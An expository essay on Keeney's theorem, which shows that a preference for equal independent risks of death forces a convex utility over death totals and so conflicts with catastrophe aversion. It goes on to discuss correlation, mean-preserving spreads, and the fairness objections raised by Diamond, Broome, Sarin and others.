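# Equal individual risk and catastrophe avoidance in public risk

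## Individual risk, total deaths and correlation

In *Equity and Public Risk*, the decision analyst Ralph Keeney (1980) uses "public risk" to mean possible deaths among members of the public. Two aims in managing it are equal individual risk, which means that nobody should bear a much higher chance of dying than anybody else, and catastrophe avoidance, which means that deaths should not come in large numbers at once. Keeney proved that, on certain assumptions, a regulator who has to site a power plant or plan flood defences cannot satisfy both. If she ranks risks by the number of deaths alone and prefers independent risks to be spread evenly, she must also prefer a small chance of many deaths to a larger chance of few.

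The typical case in Keeney's companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk* (1980), is a large project where a small group bears the risk from pollution or accidents and a different group gets the benefits. The usual measure for such projects is the expected number of deaths, which is the same whether the risk falls on a few people or many, and whether the deaths would happen one at a time or all at once.

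### Three prospects with the same individual risks

Suppose 100 people each have a 1 in 100 chance of dying from some hazard. That chance is each person's individual risk. The expected number of deaths is the sum of the individual risks, here 100 × 0.01 = 1, whether or not the deaths are independent. The same individual risks are compatible with many patterns of correlation between the deaths.

In prospect A, a lottery picks exactly one of the 100 people, and that person dies. In prospect B, each person has a 1 in 100 risk of dying, independent of everyone else's, as with scattered road accidents. Usually nobody dies or one person does, but two or more die about a quarter of the time. The probability that all 100 die is 10⁻²⁰⁰. In prospect C, there is a 1 in 100 chance that a single event kills everybody, and otherwise nobody dies.

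| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Individual risk | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| Expected deaths | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Probability of no deaths | 0 | 0.366 | 0.99 |
| Probability of exactly one death | 1 | 0.370 | 0 |
| Probability of two or more deaths | 0 | 0.264 | 0.01 |
| Correlation between any two people's deaths | −1/99 | 0 | 1 |
| Variance of the total | 0 | 0.99 | 99 |

A person who cares only about her own survival has no reason to prefer any of the three options. It is less obvious whether a planner does. Hammerton, Jones-Lee and Abbott (1982), in *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results*, asked members of the public to choose between A, the certain loss of one as yet unidentified life, and B, independent risks of 1/N for each of N people. The choice between B and C is the old question in accident policy of how to weigh one accident that kills N people against N accidents that kill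 one person each. Rheinberger and Treich (2016), in *Attitudes Toward Catastrophe*, treat it as a comparison between many independent risks and a single risk that everybody shares.

### Dependence and the variance of the total

Dependence is how one person's death changes the probability of another's. Suppose we learn that one of the 100 people has died. Under B, everyone else's chance of dying is still 1 in 100. Under C it rises to 100%, and under A it falls to zero.

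The correlation coefficient $r$ is one measure of this. If two people each have risk $p$, the probability that both die is

$$p^2 + r\,p(1-p),$$

which is the equal-risk case of a formula in Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017), *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World*. With $r = 0$ this is just $p^2$, as it should be for independent risks. With $r = 1$ it is $p$: whenever one dies, so does the other. In prospect A two people never die together, so the expression has to equal zero, and with $p = 0.01$ that makes $r$ equal to −1/99.

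The variance of the total is the average squared distance between the number of deaths and its mean. Each of $n$ people contributes $p(1-p)$ to it. Each pair of people contributes a further $2r\,p(1-p)$, and there are $n(n-1)/2$ pairs. Adding up,

$$\text{variance} = np(1-p)\,[1 + (n-1)r].$$

For the 100 people, $np(1-p)$ is 0.99, and the bracket is 0 in prospect A, 1 in B and 100 in C. These values give the last row of the table.

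Because the variance formula multiplies the correlation by $n-1$, even a small positive correlation can greatly increase the variance in a large population. If a million people each face a risk of 1 in 100, the expected number of deaths is 10,000. If the risks are independent, the standard deviation (the square root of the variance) is about 100, and the toll will almost certainly be close to 10,000. If every pair instead has a correlation of 0.01, too small to notice by watching two neighbours, the variance grows by a factor of about 10,000. The standard deviation rises to roughly 9,950, nearly as large as the expected toll. A correlation common to all pairs can't be similarly negative, because a variance can't be negative. Its lower limit is −1/(n−1), which is practically zero in a large population.

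Correlations between pairs of deaths only partly describe how deaths in a larger group depend on each other. Bernard and colleagues construct a case with three people, each of whom has a 1/2 risk of death. Exactly two of them die with probability 3/4, and nobody dies with probability 1/4. Any two of the deaths have zero correlation, and the variance of the total is 3/4, the same as if all three deaths were independent. But with independent deaths there would be a 1/8 chance that all three people die, which is impossible in this case.

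### Utility over the number of deaths

To compare prospects, a planner needs a way to value the possible death totals. The standard tool is a utility function $u(d)$, which assigns a value to each number of deaths $d$. The planner multiplies the value of each total by its probability, adds the products to get the prospect's expected utility, and prefers the prospect with the highest expected utility. The function slopes down because more deaths are worse. The comparison of A, B and C depends on how it curves.

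On a linear curve, such as $u = -d$, every death counts the same. On a concave curve, such as $u = -d^2$, each further death counts for more than the one before. The first lowers $u$ by 1, the second by 3 and the hundredth by 199. On a convex curve, such as $u = -\sqrt{d}$, each further death counts for less. The first lowers $u$ by 1 and the hundredth by about 0.05.

| Utility of $d$ deaths | A | B | C |
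|---|---|---|---|
| $-d^2$ (concave, risk-averse) | −1 | −1.99 | −100 |
| $-d$ (linear, risk-neutral) | −1 | −1 | −1 |
| $-\sqrt{d}$ (convex, risk-prone) | −1 | −0.77 | −0.10 |

So the planner with the concave curve ranks A above B above C, the one with the convex curve has the reverse order, and the one with the straight line is indifferent. The planner with convex utility still wants to avoid deaths, but she thinks a hundred deaths are less than a hundred times as bad as one. She therefore favors C, which has a 99% chance of no deaths.

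These rankings don't depend on the particular curves, because B and C are mean-preserving spreads of A, and C is a mean-preserving spread of B. A mean-preserving spread moves probability from the middle of a distribution towards both ends without changing the average. For example, moving a probability of 0.01 away from "one death" in A, with 0.0099 going to "no deaths" and 0.0001 to "100 deaths", keeps the average at one death. Moving all of A's probability in the same proportions produces C. The economist Michèle Cohen notes that a decision-maker who maximises expected utility dislikes every mean-preserving spread if and only if her utility function is concave.

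### What makes one risk more catastrophic than another

Keeney's own definition covers only risks with two possible outcomes, a given number of deaths or none. As the philosopher H. Orri Stefánsson states it in *Catastrophic Risk*, a probability $p$ of $k$ deaths is more catastrophic than a probability $p'$ of $k'$ deaths if the expected deaths are equal, $pk = p'k'$, and $k > k'$. A one in a million chance of a million deaths is more catastrophic than one certain death. A railway with a 1 in 155 chance each day of a crash that kills 155 people is more catastrophic than a road network that kills exactly one person a day.

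The definition is purely comparative and sets no threshold above which an event is a catastrophe. It applies only when two risks have the same expected deaths. Stefánsson defends this restriction because a preference between risks with different expected deaths might reflect only that difference. He is more worried that the definition requires exact probabilities, which are missing for many of the risks that people most readily call catastrophic.

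It applies directly to A (one death for certain) and C (100 deaths with probability 0.01) but not to B, where any total from 0 to 100 is possible. Bernard and colleagues, like Rheinberger and Treich, therefore use a wider definition. Of two distributions with the same mean, the more catastrophic is the one with lower expected utility for every concave utility function or, equivalently, the one that is a mean-preserving spread of the other. Catastrophe aversion is then a preference for the less spread-out distribution of total deaths when expected deaths are fixed, catastrophe acceptance is the opposite preference, and catastrophe neutrality is indifference. Bernard and colleagues prove a result that implies A is the least catastrophic distribution these 100 individual risks allow and C the most.

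The change of definition does not affect the ranking of A, B and C, so long as the planner maximises expected utility. Such a planner dislikes the more catastrophic of every pair of two-outcome risks exactly when she holds that the harm per death rises with the number of deaths. Each possible total in B then does at least as much harm per death as the single death in A, and no more than the 100 deaths in C, so B ranks between them. For other comparisons the two definitions can give different results. Suppose a planner assigns harms of 1, 3 and 4.8 to one, two and three deaths. The harm per death rises (1, 1.5, 1.6), which makes her averse to catastrophe in Keeney's sense. But she would rather toss a coin between one death and three, with an average harm of 2.9, than accept two deaths for certain. Because the coin toss is a mean-preserving spread of the two certain deaths, she is not consistently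 catastrophe averse on the wider definition.

The wider definition is also stricter than a comparison of variances. Every mean-preserving spread raises the variance, but a higher variance need not come from such a spread, and the definition leaves some pairs of distributions unranked. In the three-person case above, the two versions have equal variances, but neither is a spread of the other, because the correlated version has a higher probability of no deaths and the independent version has a higher probability of three. Catastrophe aversion also involves more than the worst case. The largest possible toll is 100 in both B and C, so a rule based only on that number would rank them equally. Rheinberger and Treich point out that a catastrophe-averse planner also cares about the likelihood of the second-worst total, the third-worst, and so on.

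### Equal chances and equal outcomes

Risk equity is a preference for more equal individual risks when expected deaths are fixed. Bernard and colleagues define it through transfers. If one person's risk is 0.03 and another's is 0.01, a transfer of 0.01 makes the risks more equitable by bringing both to 0.02. A smaller transfer also improves equity, but by less. A transfer only requires that the planner can choose between policies that divide risk differently between the two people.

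Prospects A, B and C each give everyone the same individual risk. If the planner in A named the victim instead of holding a lottery, one person would have a risk of 1 and the other 99 a risk of 0, but the total would still be one death for certain. *Shared destinies and the measurement of social risk equity* (Gajdos, Weymark and Zoli, 2009) describes a less stark case, in which a hurricane threatens two cities of 50 people each and will destroy at most one of them. The government can spend its emergency budget on protecting either city or split it equally between them. By construction, all three policies have the same probability of 50 deaths and otherwise no deaths, but only the even split gives every resident the same individual risk.

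Outcome equality is a preference for people ending up with the same fate, all alive or all dead. Prospect C guarantees this, A rules it out because one person always dies and 99 always live, and B achieves it only if nobody dies or, in an extremely unlikely case, everybody does. If we pick two of the 100 people at random, the probability that one lives and the other dies is 0.02 in A, 0.0198 in B and 0 in C. An egalitarian about outcomes who measures inequality this way has a strong reason to favour C, but hardly any reason to prefer A or B over the other.

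Stefánsson distinguishes equal chances from equal outcomes using the example of a village with two doctors, Ann and Bob. If Ann is certain to die and Bob to survive, giving each an independent 1/2 risk of death instead makes their chances equal. If a coin toss decides which of them dies, their chances are already equal, but their outcomes will differ. A policy under which a coin toss decides whether both die or neither does makes their outcomes equal too. Both changes keep the expected number of deaths at one, but they make it possible for the village to lose both doctors.

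Gajdos and colleagues also give a smaller-scale example of the choice between A and C. A boat with four passengers is sinking, and its lifeboat is built for two. The skipper can draw lots for the two places, so that exactly two passengers die, or he can let all four aboard, with an even chance that the lifeboat sinks and all four drown. Either way, each passenger has a 1/2 chance of dying. A skipper who wants to avoid the larger loss would draw lots, one who wants the passengers to share the same fate would let them all board, and one who counts only expected deaths would have no preference.

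Economists usually call equality of chances "ex ante" (before the event) and equality of outcomes "ex post" (after it). Keeney and Winkler (1985), in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, and Sarin (1985), in *Measuring Equity in Public Risk*, measure the two separately and count each alongside the number of deaths. A planner whose utility depends only on the number of deaths can't do that. She must value prospect A the same as the version in which she names the victim, because each ends in exactly one death, and any concern she has for equal chances must show up in how she values the totals.

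## Keeney's theorem and its assumptions

If a planner's utility depends only on the number of deaths, her concern for equal individual risk can affect only the shape of her utility function. In *Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney proved that this concern requires the function to be convex.

To state the theorem exactly, suppose that $N$ people face independent risks of death, and take any two of them with different risks, $p > q$. A transfer moves an amount of risk $\delta$ from the first person to the second. It leaves everyone else's risk alone, and it is at most half the gap between the two, so they never change places. The planner satisfies the equity condition if she prefers the result of every such transfer, provided that the deaths are still independent afterwards. The theorem is that her utility function must then have

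$$u(k) - 2u(k+1) + u(k+2) > 0 \quad \text{for } k = 0, 1, \dots, N-2.$$

The left-hand side is the harm done by death number $k+1$ minus the harm done by the death after it. If this difference is always positive, each further death counts for less than the one before, which is what convexity means here. Blanchet, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Equity and Aggregate Ambiguity*, call the condition "discrete convexity" because deaths come in whole numbers. They also allow the difference to be zero, so their condition includes a planner who is indifferent to how the risk is distributed.

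### The proof for two people

Suppose one person has a 0.2 risk of dying and another has none. The planner can move half of the risk to the second person, so that each has a risk of 0.1.

| | Risks of 0.2 and 0 | Risks of 0.1 and 0.1 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0.80 | 0.81 | +0.01 |
| One person dies | 0.20 | 0.18 | −0.02 |
| Both die | 0 | 0.01 | +0.01 |

The expected number of deaths is 0.2 in both columns. The equal split takes 0.02 away from the probability of exactly one death and gives half of that to each extreme, so it is a mean-preserving spread. Multiplying the changes by the utilities, the planner's expected utility changes by

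$$0.01\,[u(0) - 2u(1) + u(2)].$$

She prefers the equal split only if the bracket is positive, so the first death must do more harm than the second. With the convex curve $-\sqrt{d}$, the bracket is about 0.59, and she gains 0.0059 from the equal split. With the concave curve $-d^2$, the bracket is −2, and she loses 0.02.

Nothing depends on the particular numbers. Bernard and colleagues write expected utility for any two people in a form equivalent to

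$$u(0) - (p+q)[u(0)-u(1)] + \pi_2\,[u(0)-2u(1)+u(2)],$$

where $\pi_2$ is the probability that both die. A transfer leaves $p+q$ unchanged, so it can matter only through $\pi_2$. For independent deaths $\pi_2$ is simply $pq$, and the transfer raises it by

$$(p-\delta)(q+\delta) - pq = \delta(p-q-\delta),$$

which is positive for every transfer that the equity condition covers. Two numbers with a fixed sum have a larger product the closer together they are, and that is really all there is to the two-person case.

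### Everyone else

In a larger population the harm from these two deaths may depend on how many other people die. Suppose that exactly $k$ of the others die. The total is then $k$, $k+1$ or $k+2$, depending on what happens to our pair. Since the deaths are independent, learning $k$ says nothing about the pair's own risks, and the two-person calculation goes through with $u(k)$, $u(k+1)$ and $u(k+2)$ in place of $u(0)$, $u(1)$ and $u(2)$. Averaging over the possible values of $k$, the transfer changes expected utility by

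$$\delta(p-q-\delta)\sum_k P(k)\,[u(k) - 2u(k+1) + u(k+2)],$$

where $P(k)$ is the probability that $k$ of the others die.

If $u$ is convex, every bracket is positive, so the sum is positive and the planner always likes the transfer. The theorem is the converse, that a planner who likes every such transfer must have convex utility. To prove it, let $k$ of the other people be certain to die and the rest be perfectly safe. The sum then has only one term, which must be positive because the equity condition covers this case too. Repeating the argument for each $k$ proves the theorem.

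Blanchet and colleagues use the fact that a series of such transfers, with some relabelling of who bears which risk, can turn any distribution of risk into any more equal one. Each transfer spreads out the total number of deaths. So if deaths are independent and their expected number is fixed, the total is most spread out when everyone bears the same risk. Bernard and colleagues point out that Hoeffding in 1956 and Karlin and Novikoff in 1963 already had analogous results in mathematical statistics. Keeney's contribution was to see what the result meant for a planner's values.

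However, a more spread-out total doesn't imply a more equal distribution of risk. Blanchet and colleagues compare three people with risks of 1/2, 1/2 and 0 to three people with risks of 3/5, 1/5 and 1/5. Both groups have one expected death, and with independent deaths the second group's total is a mean-preserving spread of the first's. Yet neither distribution of risk is more equal than the other, because the second raises both the lowest and the highest individual risk. A planner with convex utility still prefers the second, because she favours any mean-preserving spread of the total, and equalising independent risks is one way to produce such a spread.

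### What each curve commits the planner to

Under convexity, the planner ranks the three prospects for 100 people in the order C, B, A, and the average harm per death falls as the death toll grows. If two risks have the same expected deaths and each has a single possible toll, the planner therefore prefers the one with the larger toll and the smaller probability. This preference is the reverse of Keeney's catastrophe aversion.

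On the curve $-\sqrt{d}$, a million deaths are a thousand times as bad as one. The planner would accept up to a 1 in 1,000 chance of a million deaths to avoid one certain death, even though the expected number of deaths at that limit is a thousand. Few people who favor equal risk would expect it to lead to preferences like this.

A planner with concave utility has the opposite problem. When deaths are independent, she favours every transfer of risk from a person with less risk to a person with more. Suppose again that there is one expected death among 100 people. With utility $-d^2$, equal risks of 0.01 have an expected utility of −1.99. If ten people bear risks of 0.1 each and the rest are safe, it is −1.9, and if two people bear risks of 1/2 each, it is −1.5. She most prefers to give one person a risk of 1 and everyone else a risk of 0, which has an expected utility of −1. She wants the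 total number of deaths to be predictable, and concentrating the risk on a few people makes it more so.

She would be just as happy with prospect A, which also produces exactly one death and gives everyone the same chance of dying. But A requires a lottery or some other mechanism that stops two people from dying together, and most hazards have no such mechanism.

### What the proof assumes

The proof uses expected utility when it multiplies each probability by a utility and adds up the results. A planner who evaluates policies this way treats probabilities only as weights on outcomes, so she can't rate a policy more highly for having equal probabilities.

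The planner must also judge outcomes only by the number of dead. If she tosses a fair coin to decide which of the two people with risks of 0.2 and 0 will face the hazard, each then has a risk of 0.1. But there is still a 0.2 chance of one death and no chance of two, so she must be indifferent between tossing the coin and not tossing it. The economist Peter Diamond and the philosopher John Broome both argued that a fair lottery can matter in its own right, which a planner who counts only the dead cannot take into account.

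The coin toss also shows why the theorem needs the risks to be independent. With independent risks of 0.1, the two people might both die, but with the coin toss they can't. If the equity condition also covered dependent risks, the planner would have to prefer the toss, and no utility function over the number of deaths could satisfy the condition. As Bernard and colleagues stress, the risks must be independent both before and after the transfer, but a policy that equalises risks may well change how the deaths depend on each other.

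Keeney compares policies with the same expected deaths and holds other things equal, including the benefits that people receive. Real proposals to spread a risk more evenly often change the expected deaths. The theorem doesn't determine how large an increase the planner should tolerate, since that depends on how strongly her utility function curves. With the function $-\sqrt{d}$, she would accept risks of about 0.103 each in place of 0.2 and 0, which is 3% more expected deaths. The equity condition also doesn't cover cases where one person has agreed to a higher risk in return for pay.

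The equity condition applies to every level of risk, and the proof used cases in which some people are certain to die. A planner might care about equality only among small, everyday risks. Suppose she assigns harms of 10, 19 and 78 to one, two and three deaths. The second death adds slightly less harm than the first, but the third adds far more. If three people face independent risks of at most 1 in 100, she prefers every transfer that makes two of them more equal, because the bracket in the formula is 1 when the third person lives and −50 when he dies, and he dies too rarely for the −50 to outweigh the 1. Yet she also strongly dislikes a common disaster. If each of the three has a 1 in 100 risk, the expected harm is about 0.30 when the deaths are independent and 0.78 when all three die together.

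This planner breaks Keeney's condition when the third person's risk exceeds 1 in 51, so she does not refute his theorem. But her example shows that a planner who prefers equality among small independent risks still has a lot of freedom in how she values death totals that such risks almost never produce. The full theorem needs a planner who prefers equality at every level of risk, however many other people are dying.

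Blanchet and colleagues attribute part of the conflict to the decision to add up deaths, and suggest that it may disappear if the planner combines individual losses in some other way. But if she treats people as interchangeable, any measure of the combined loss is still a function of how many of them die, and the theorem still applies to her utility as a function of that number. Another measure can, however, change what she regards as a large loss. For instance, if she cares only whether anybody dies, she sees a hundred deaths as no worse than one. She can then prefer equal risks and still avoid catastrophes as she defines them, though her definition is odd.

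### Equal risk does not by itself favour correlated deaths

Hammerton and colleagues present Keeney's result as a choice between two prospects, in which a preference for equitable risk implies a preference for B, independent risks, over A, the certain loss of one unidentified life. This is right given all of Keeney's assumptions. But everyone has a 1 in 100 risk in A, B and C, so a concern for equal chances alone gives no reason to choose any of them over the others, or to prefer that deaths be correlated.

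The planner prefers C because her curve is convex. It is convex because she wanted equal independent risks and could express that preference only through the curve. But the curve applies to every distribution of deaths, including those where the individual risks were already equal.

If she may score her wish for equal risks separately, the link no longer holds, and she can prefer equal risks while also wanting to avoid catastrophes. Suppose she subtracts two penalties from a score of zero. The first is the expected value of $d^2$, which makes her averse to catastrophe. The second is twice the sum of the squared differences between each person's risk and the average risk. Risks of 0.2 and 0 then score −0.20 − 0.04 = −0.24, and independent risks of 0.1 each score −0.22, so she prefers the equal split. In A, B and C the second penalty is zero, so she prefers A to B and B to C, like any planner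 with a concave curve.

This works for any number of people with independent risks. A transfer increases the first penalty by $2\delta(p-q-\delta)$ and reduces the sum of squared differences by the same amount, so doubling the weight on that sum is enough to make the transfer always worthwhile. But she has to give up Keeney's framework, because the second penalty squares the probabilities themselves, and no expected utility over death totals can reproduce that. Keeney's theorem assumes that public risks should be ranked by such an expected utility, so whether the loss is serious depends on how good the reasons are for that assumption.

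### How large the effect is

The variance of the total offers a simple way of measuring how much equal risks spread out the number of deaths. If the deaths are independent, each person contributes $p_i(1-p_i)$, so

$$\text{variance} = \sum_i p_i - \sum_i p_i^2.$$

The first sum is the expected number of deaths, which a transfer does not change. Spreading the risk reduces only the second sum, which is already tiny when the individual risks are small. Here are the figures for ten expected deaths.

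| People who share the risk equally | Risk for each | Variance of the total |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.5 | 5 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 9 |
| 10,000 | 0.001 | 9.99 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.00001 | 9.9999 |

The difference is large only at the top of the table, where a few people face a very high chance of dying. Going from 10,000 people to a million cuts each person's risk by a factor of 100, which most people would call a big gain in equity, and raises the variance by only 0.0099. The chance that nobody dies is about 1 in 22,000 in both cases.

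If a single event could instead kill all million people with probability 0.00001, individual risks and expected deaths would be the same as in the last row, but the variance would be almost ten million. Even a correlation of about one in a billion between each pair of people would add as much variance as the move from 10,000 people to a million. In large populations, dependence between deaths affects the spread of the total far more than how evenly the risks are distributed.

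In these cases, the curvature of $-\sqrt{d}$ has little effect on the choice that was supposed to justify it, but a large effect on a choice that has nothing to do with equal chances. The planner values the move from 10,000 people to a million about as much as preventing 0.00025 expected deaths. But the event that might kill all million people has an expected utility of −0.01, compared with about −3.12 if the deaths are independent. She regards a 1 in 100,000 chance of a million deaths as no worse than a 1 in 100 chance of a single death.

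A planner who is averse to catastrophe loses little by sharing the risk more widely. On the curve $-d^2$, sharing it among a million people instead of 10,000 lowers her expected utility by 0.0099, whereas one further death on top of ten would lower her utility by 21. If she attaches even a slight separate value to equal chances, that value can outweigh this loss. The two aims still conflict in principle, but the conflict is very small in practice when deaths are independent and individual risks are small.

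The theorem requires convexity but no particular degree of it, so a very slightly convex function such as $-d^{0.99}$ satisfies it. With this function, the planner considers the event that might kill a million people about 11% less bad than independent risks with the same ten expected deaths. She still prefers the risk of catastrophe, which conflicts with catastrophe aversion, but she is close to counting only expected deaths.

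### Choosing among convex utility functions

In the companion paper, *Utility Functions for Equity and Public Risk*, Keeney looks for utility functions that fit various basic attitudes towards risk equity. The choice narrows a great deal if the planner also thinks that the extra risk she would accept to equalise two people's chances of dying should not depend on how many others are certain to die. The harm from each further death must then be a constant fraction of the harm from the one before, and the equity condition requires this fraction to be less than one.

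If the fraction is 0.9, the first death counts as a harm of 1, the second as 0.9, the third as 0.81, and so on. These harms never add up to more than 10, so a million deaths would be at most ten times as bad as one. If the fraction is 0.999999, a million deaths are about 632,000 times as bad as one. Both functions satisfy the equity condition at every level of risk. A planner using such a function would have to choose the fraction by thinking directly about large disasters, because her views on fairness between two people would do little to help her choose between 0.999999 and 1.

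### Which equity axioms can hold together

Keeney assumes independent deaths and a single equity condition. Fishburn (1984), in *Equity Axioms for Public Risks*, instead considers a society of two people with four possible outcomes: both live, only the first dies, only the second dies, or both die. He analyses six axioms about how a given total risk should be distributed over these outcomes, and looks for the largest mutually compatible sets. He does this first for an ordinal utility function, which only ranks the distributions, and then for a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function, which ranks them by expected utility.

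The second requirement is more restrictive, and four ways of distributing a total risk of 0.2 show why.

| | Both live | Only the first dies | Only the second dies | Both die |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One person bears the risk | 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides who bears it | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Independent risks of 0.1 | 0.81 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| One event threatens both | 0.90 | 0 | 0 | 0.10 |

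If the planner maximises expected utility and treats the two people alike, the two-person formula applies to all four rows. With the total risk fixed, only the last column can affect her ranking, so she must be indifferent between the first two rows. If she likes the two people to share a common fate, she ranks the last row first, then the independent risks, then the first two rows. If she dislikes it, she reverses that order. If she doesn't care about common fates, she ranks all four equally. Gajdos and colleagues note that Fishburn's axioms distinguish these three attitudes. Within expected utility, the planner's attitude to common fates also determines whether she likes equal independent risks, so she cannot favour the coin toss over the first row and still dislike joint deaths.

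An ordinal utility function would let her penalise both the gap between the two people's risks and the probability that both die. She would then rank the coin toss above everything else in the table, and the independent risks above the single event that threatens both. The first row's rank would depend on the sizes of the penalties. This is another, smaller example of scoring equal chances separately.

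Bovens and Fleurbaey (2012), in *Evaluating Life or Death Prospects*, also begin with two people and independent risks. They find that a planner has more ways to respect aims about chances and outcomes together when the only outcomes are life and death than when people can end up at many levels of well-being. For example, when Keeney's planner replaces risks of 0.2 and 0 with independent risks of 0.1, she equalises the chances and also raises the probability that the two people share the same fate from 0.80 to 0.82. By using a convex curve, she promotes both kinds of equality but accepts a greater chance of large simultaneous losses.

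Fishburn and Straffin (1989), in *Equity Considerations in Public Risks Evaluation*, extend the search for compatible axioms to comparisons between whole distributions of possible deaths. They also identify a form of what they call dispersive equity. Gajdos and colleagues describe concerns of this kind as a wish to spread risks over many families or neighbourhoods instead of concentrating them in a few. A planner who counts only the number of deaths is indifferent between ten deaths in one street and ten deaths in ten different towns, whether her utility function is concave or convex.

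## The case for equal chances

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi gave one of the best-known arguments for utilitarianism. He assumed that each person's preferences and society's preferences all satisfy the axioms of expected utility theory, and that society is indifferent between two prospects whenever every member is. It follows that society must rank prospects by a weighted sum of people's utilities.

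In *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, Diamond (1967) objected to the assumption about society. Suppose a planner has one indivisible good, say a donated kidney, and Ann and Bob have equal claims to it. She can give it to Ann outright or toss a coin. If their utilities have equal weight, the sum is the same either way, so she must be indifferent. Diamond thought she should toss the coin, since otherwise Bob never has a chance.

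Diamond criticized the sure-thing principle, under which a decision-maker should ignore any state of the world in which her options have the same result. Suppose a planner can either give a kidney to Ann outright or toss a coin, with Ann getting it on heads and Bob on tails. Both options have the same result on heads, so only tails matters. On tails, the choice is between Bob and Ann having the kidney, and the planner has no preference between them. Under the principle, she therefore may not prefer the toss. Diamond accepted the principle for a person who chooses for herself, but he rejected it for social choice because "society is also interested in the process of choice" (quoted in Bovens 2014, *Concerns for the Poorly Off in Ordering Risky Prospects*).

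Harsanyi replied in 1975 that anyone who acts for other people must meet higher standards of rationality than in her private affairs. Amartya Sen answered that a higher standard of rationality need not include the independence axiom, a close relative of the sure-thing principle. Under the independence axiom, the better of two prospects must stay better when each is mixed with the same third prospect in the same proportions. *Utilitarian Theorems and Equivalence of Utility Theories* (2023) adds that another of Harsanyi's axioms makes society's attitude to risk exactly match that of the person affected. A planner who thinks the higher standard means more caution with other people's lives than with her own can't accept this other axiom.

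Another response changes what a theory of social choice describes. In *Utilitarian Social Choice and Distributional Welfare Analysis* (2024), the planner herself chooses at random, and the resulting theory favours Diamond's coin toss.

### The plant's neighbours

With public risks, the planner distributes a chance of harm. Suppose a power plant supplies a whole city, but only the people who live beside it could die in an accident. They can complain that they bear the risk of supplying everyone else with electricity. They can make this complaint before any accident, and most of them will still have it if the plant closes without one. In that case nobody has been killed, so their complaint is about their unequal chances of dying, not the number of deaths or who died.

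Gajdos and colleagues give the example of a levee that fully protects one neighbourhood from floods and leaves the rest of the city unprotected. Society may consider this worse than a longer system of levees that reduces the risk across the whole city but does not eliminate it.

The neighbours of the plant have two grievances: they bear more risk than other people, and they get no more benefit. *Equity in Social Risk* (Keller and Sarin, 1988) has a model for each. The fair-risk model leaves benefits out and suits cases where everyone benefits equally. Under the envy-free model, a distribution is envy-free if nobody would prefer someone else's combination of risk and benefit to her own. If the neighbours get enough extra benefit to make up for the risk, by their own trade-offs, the planner may prefer an unequal distribution of risk to an equal one, so the right remedy may be to pay them.

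Sounderpandian (1989), in *Ex Ante Equity in Public Risk*, wants the definition of equal chances to take account of historical inequity as well. An equal share of a new risk could then be too much for people who already live beside an incinerator.

### Broome's objection to Keeney

In *Equity in Risk Bearing*, Broome (1982) used an argument like Diamond's against Keeney, whose planner must be indifferent between choosing the victim by a fair draw and naming the victim directly. Broome concluded that von Neumann–Morgenstern utility functions are incompatible with valuing fairness, and that Keeney's conclusion about risk-proneness is invalid.

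This challenges what Keeney's proof tells us about people who care about fairness, not the proof itself. Keeney's planner prefers a more variable death toll only because her utility function can't favour equal risks any other way. A planner who values fairness itself need not share that preference.

### Separate scores for deaths, chances and outcomes

In *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks*, Keeney and Winkler combine loss of life, equality of chances and equality of outcomes in one von Neumann–Morgenstern model. They treat equality of chances as a property of the process, and the planner addresses it by analysing whole decision strategies. Sarin's *Measuring Equity in Public Risk* has a similar model with a worked example for two people, who could also stand for two groups, such as the workers in a nuclear plant and everybody outside it. He compares four prospects,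 each with one expected death.

| | Deaths | Equal outcomes | Equal chances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both die or neither does, with equal probability | −0.5 | 1 | 0 |
| A coin toss decides who dies | −0.25 | 0 | 0 |
| Independent risks of 1/2 | −0.375 | 0.5 | 0 |
| A named person dies | −0.25 | 0 | −1 |

The score for deaths is the expected value of $-(d/2)^2$, a concave function. The score for equal outcomes is the probability that the two people share the same fate. For equal chances, Sarin adds up the distances between each person's risk and the average, then takes the negative. The planner multiplies each score by a weight and adds the results.

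The coin toss and the named victim differ only in the last column, so she prefers the toss if she gives equal chances any weight. Her ranking of the first three rows depends on the other two weights. If equal outcomes have more than a quarter of the weight of deaths, she puts the shared fate first, the independent risks second and the coin toss third, and she reverses this order if they have less than a quarter.

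That threshold is Keeney's convexity condition again. Two people share a fate exactly when zero or two of them die, so the planner could add the score for equal outcomes to her curve over deaths. The combined curve is convex when the weight is above a quarter. Only the last column contains something that no curve over deaths can express.

Giving weight to equal chances also lets her avoid Keeney's conflict, much as the separate penalty for unequal risks did earlier. If she gives no weight to equal outcomes, she is averse to catastrophe. Moving from risks of 0.2 and 0 to independent risks of 0.1 then lowers her score for deaths by 0.005 and raises her score for equal chances by 0.2, so she prefers the equal split if equal chances have more than a fortieth of the weight of deaths.

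Sarin's measure of equal chances is less satisfactory in larger groups. If four people have risks of 0.4, 0.2, 0 and 0, and the planner equalises the first two at 0.3, the distances from the average add up to 0.6 both before and after the change. The sum of the squared distances would fall, reflecting the improvement, and Sarin allows for other measures.

A planner who scores chances and outcomes separately can still choose unequal risks. Bovens has her evaluate a prospect once by people's chances and once by the possible outcomes, and then take a weighted average. Suppose that she dislikes both unequal chances and the possibility that society as a whole does badly. For each concern, she replaces the ordinary average of two equally weighted numbers $x$ and $y$ with $((\sqrt{x}+\sqrt{y})/2)^2$, which is lower when they are far apart. If life counts as 1 and death as 0, and the two evaluations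 have equal weight, a coin toss over which of two people dies scores 0.5. Naming the victim scores 0.375, and so does an even chance that both die together. She therefore prefers the coin toss to naming the victim, as Diamond wanted, and also prefers it to risking both deaths at once. But independent risks of 0.1 each score 0.889, while risks of 0.2 and 0 score 0.892, so she leaves the whole risk with one person. She would prefer the equal split only if she gave chances nearly three times as much weight as outcomes.

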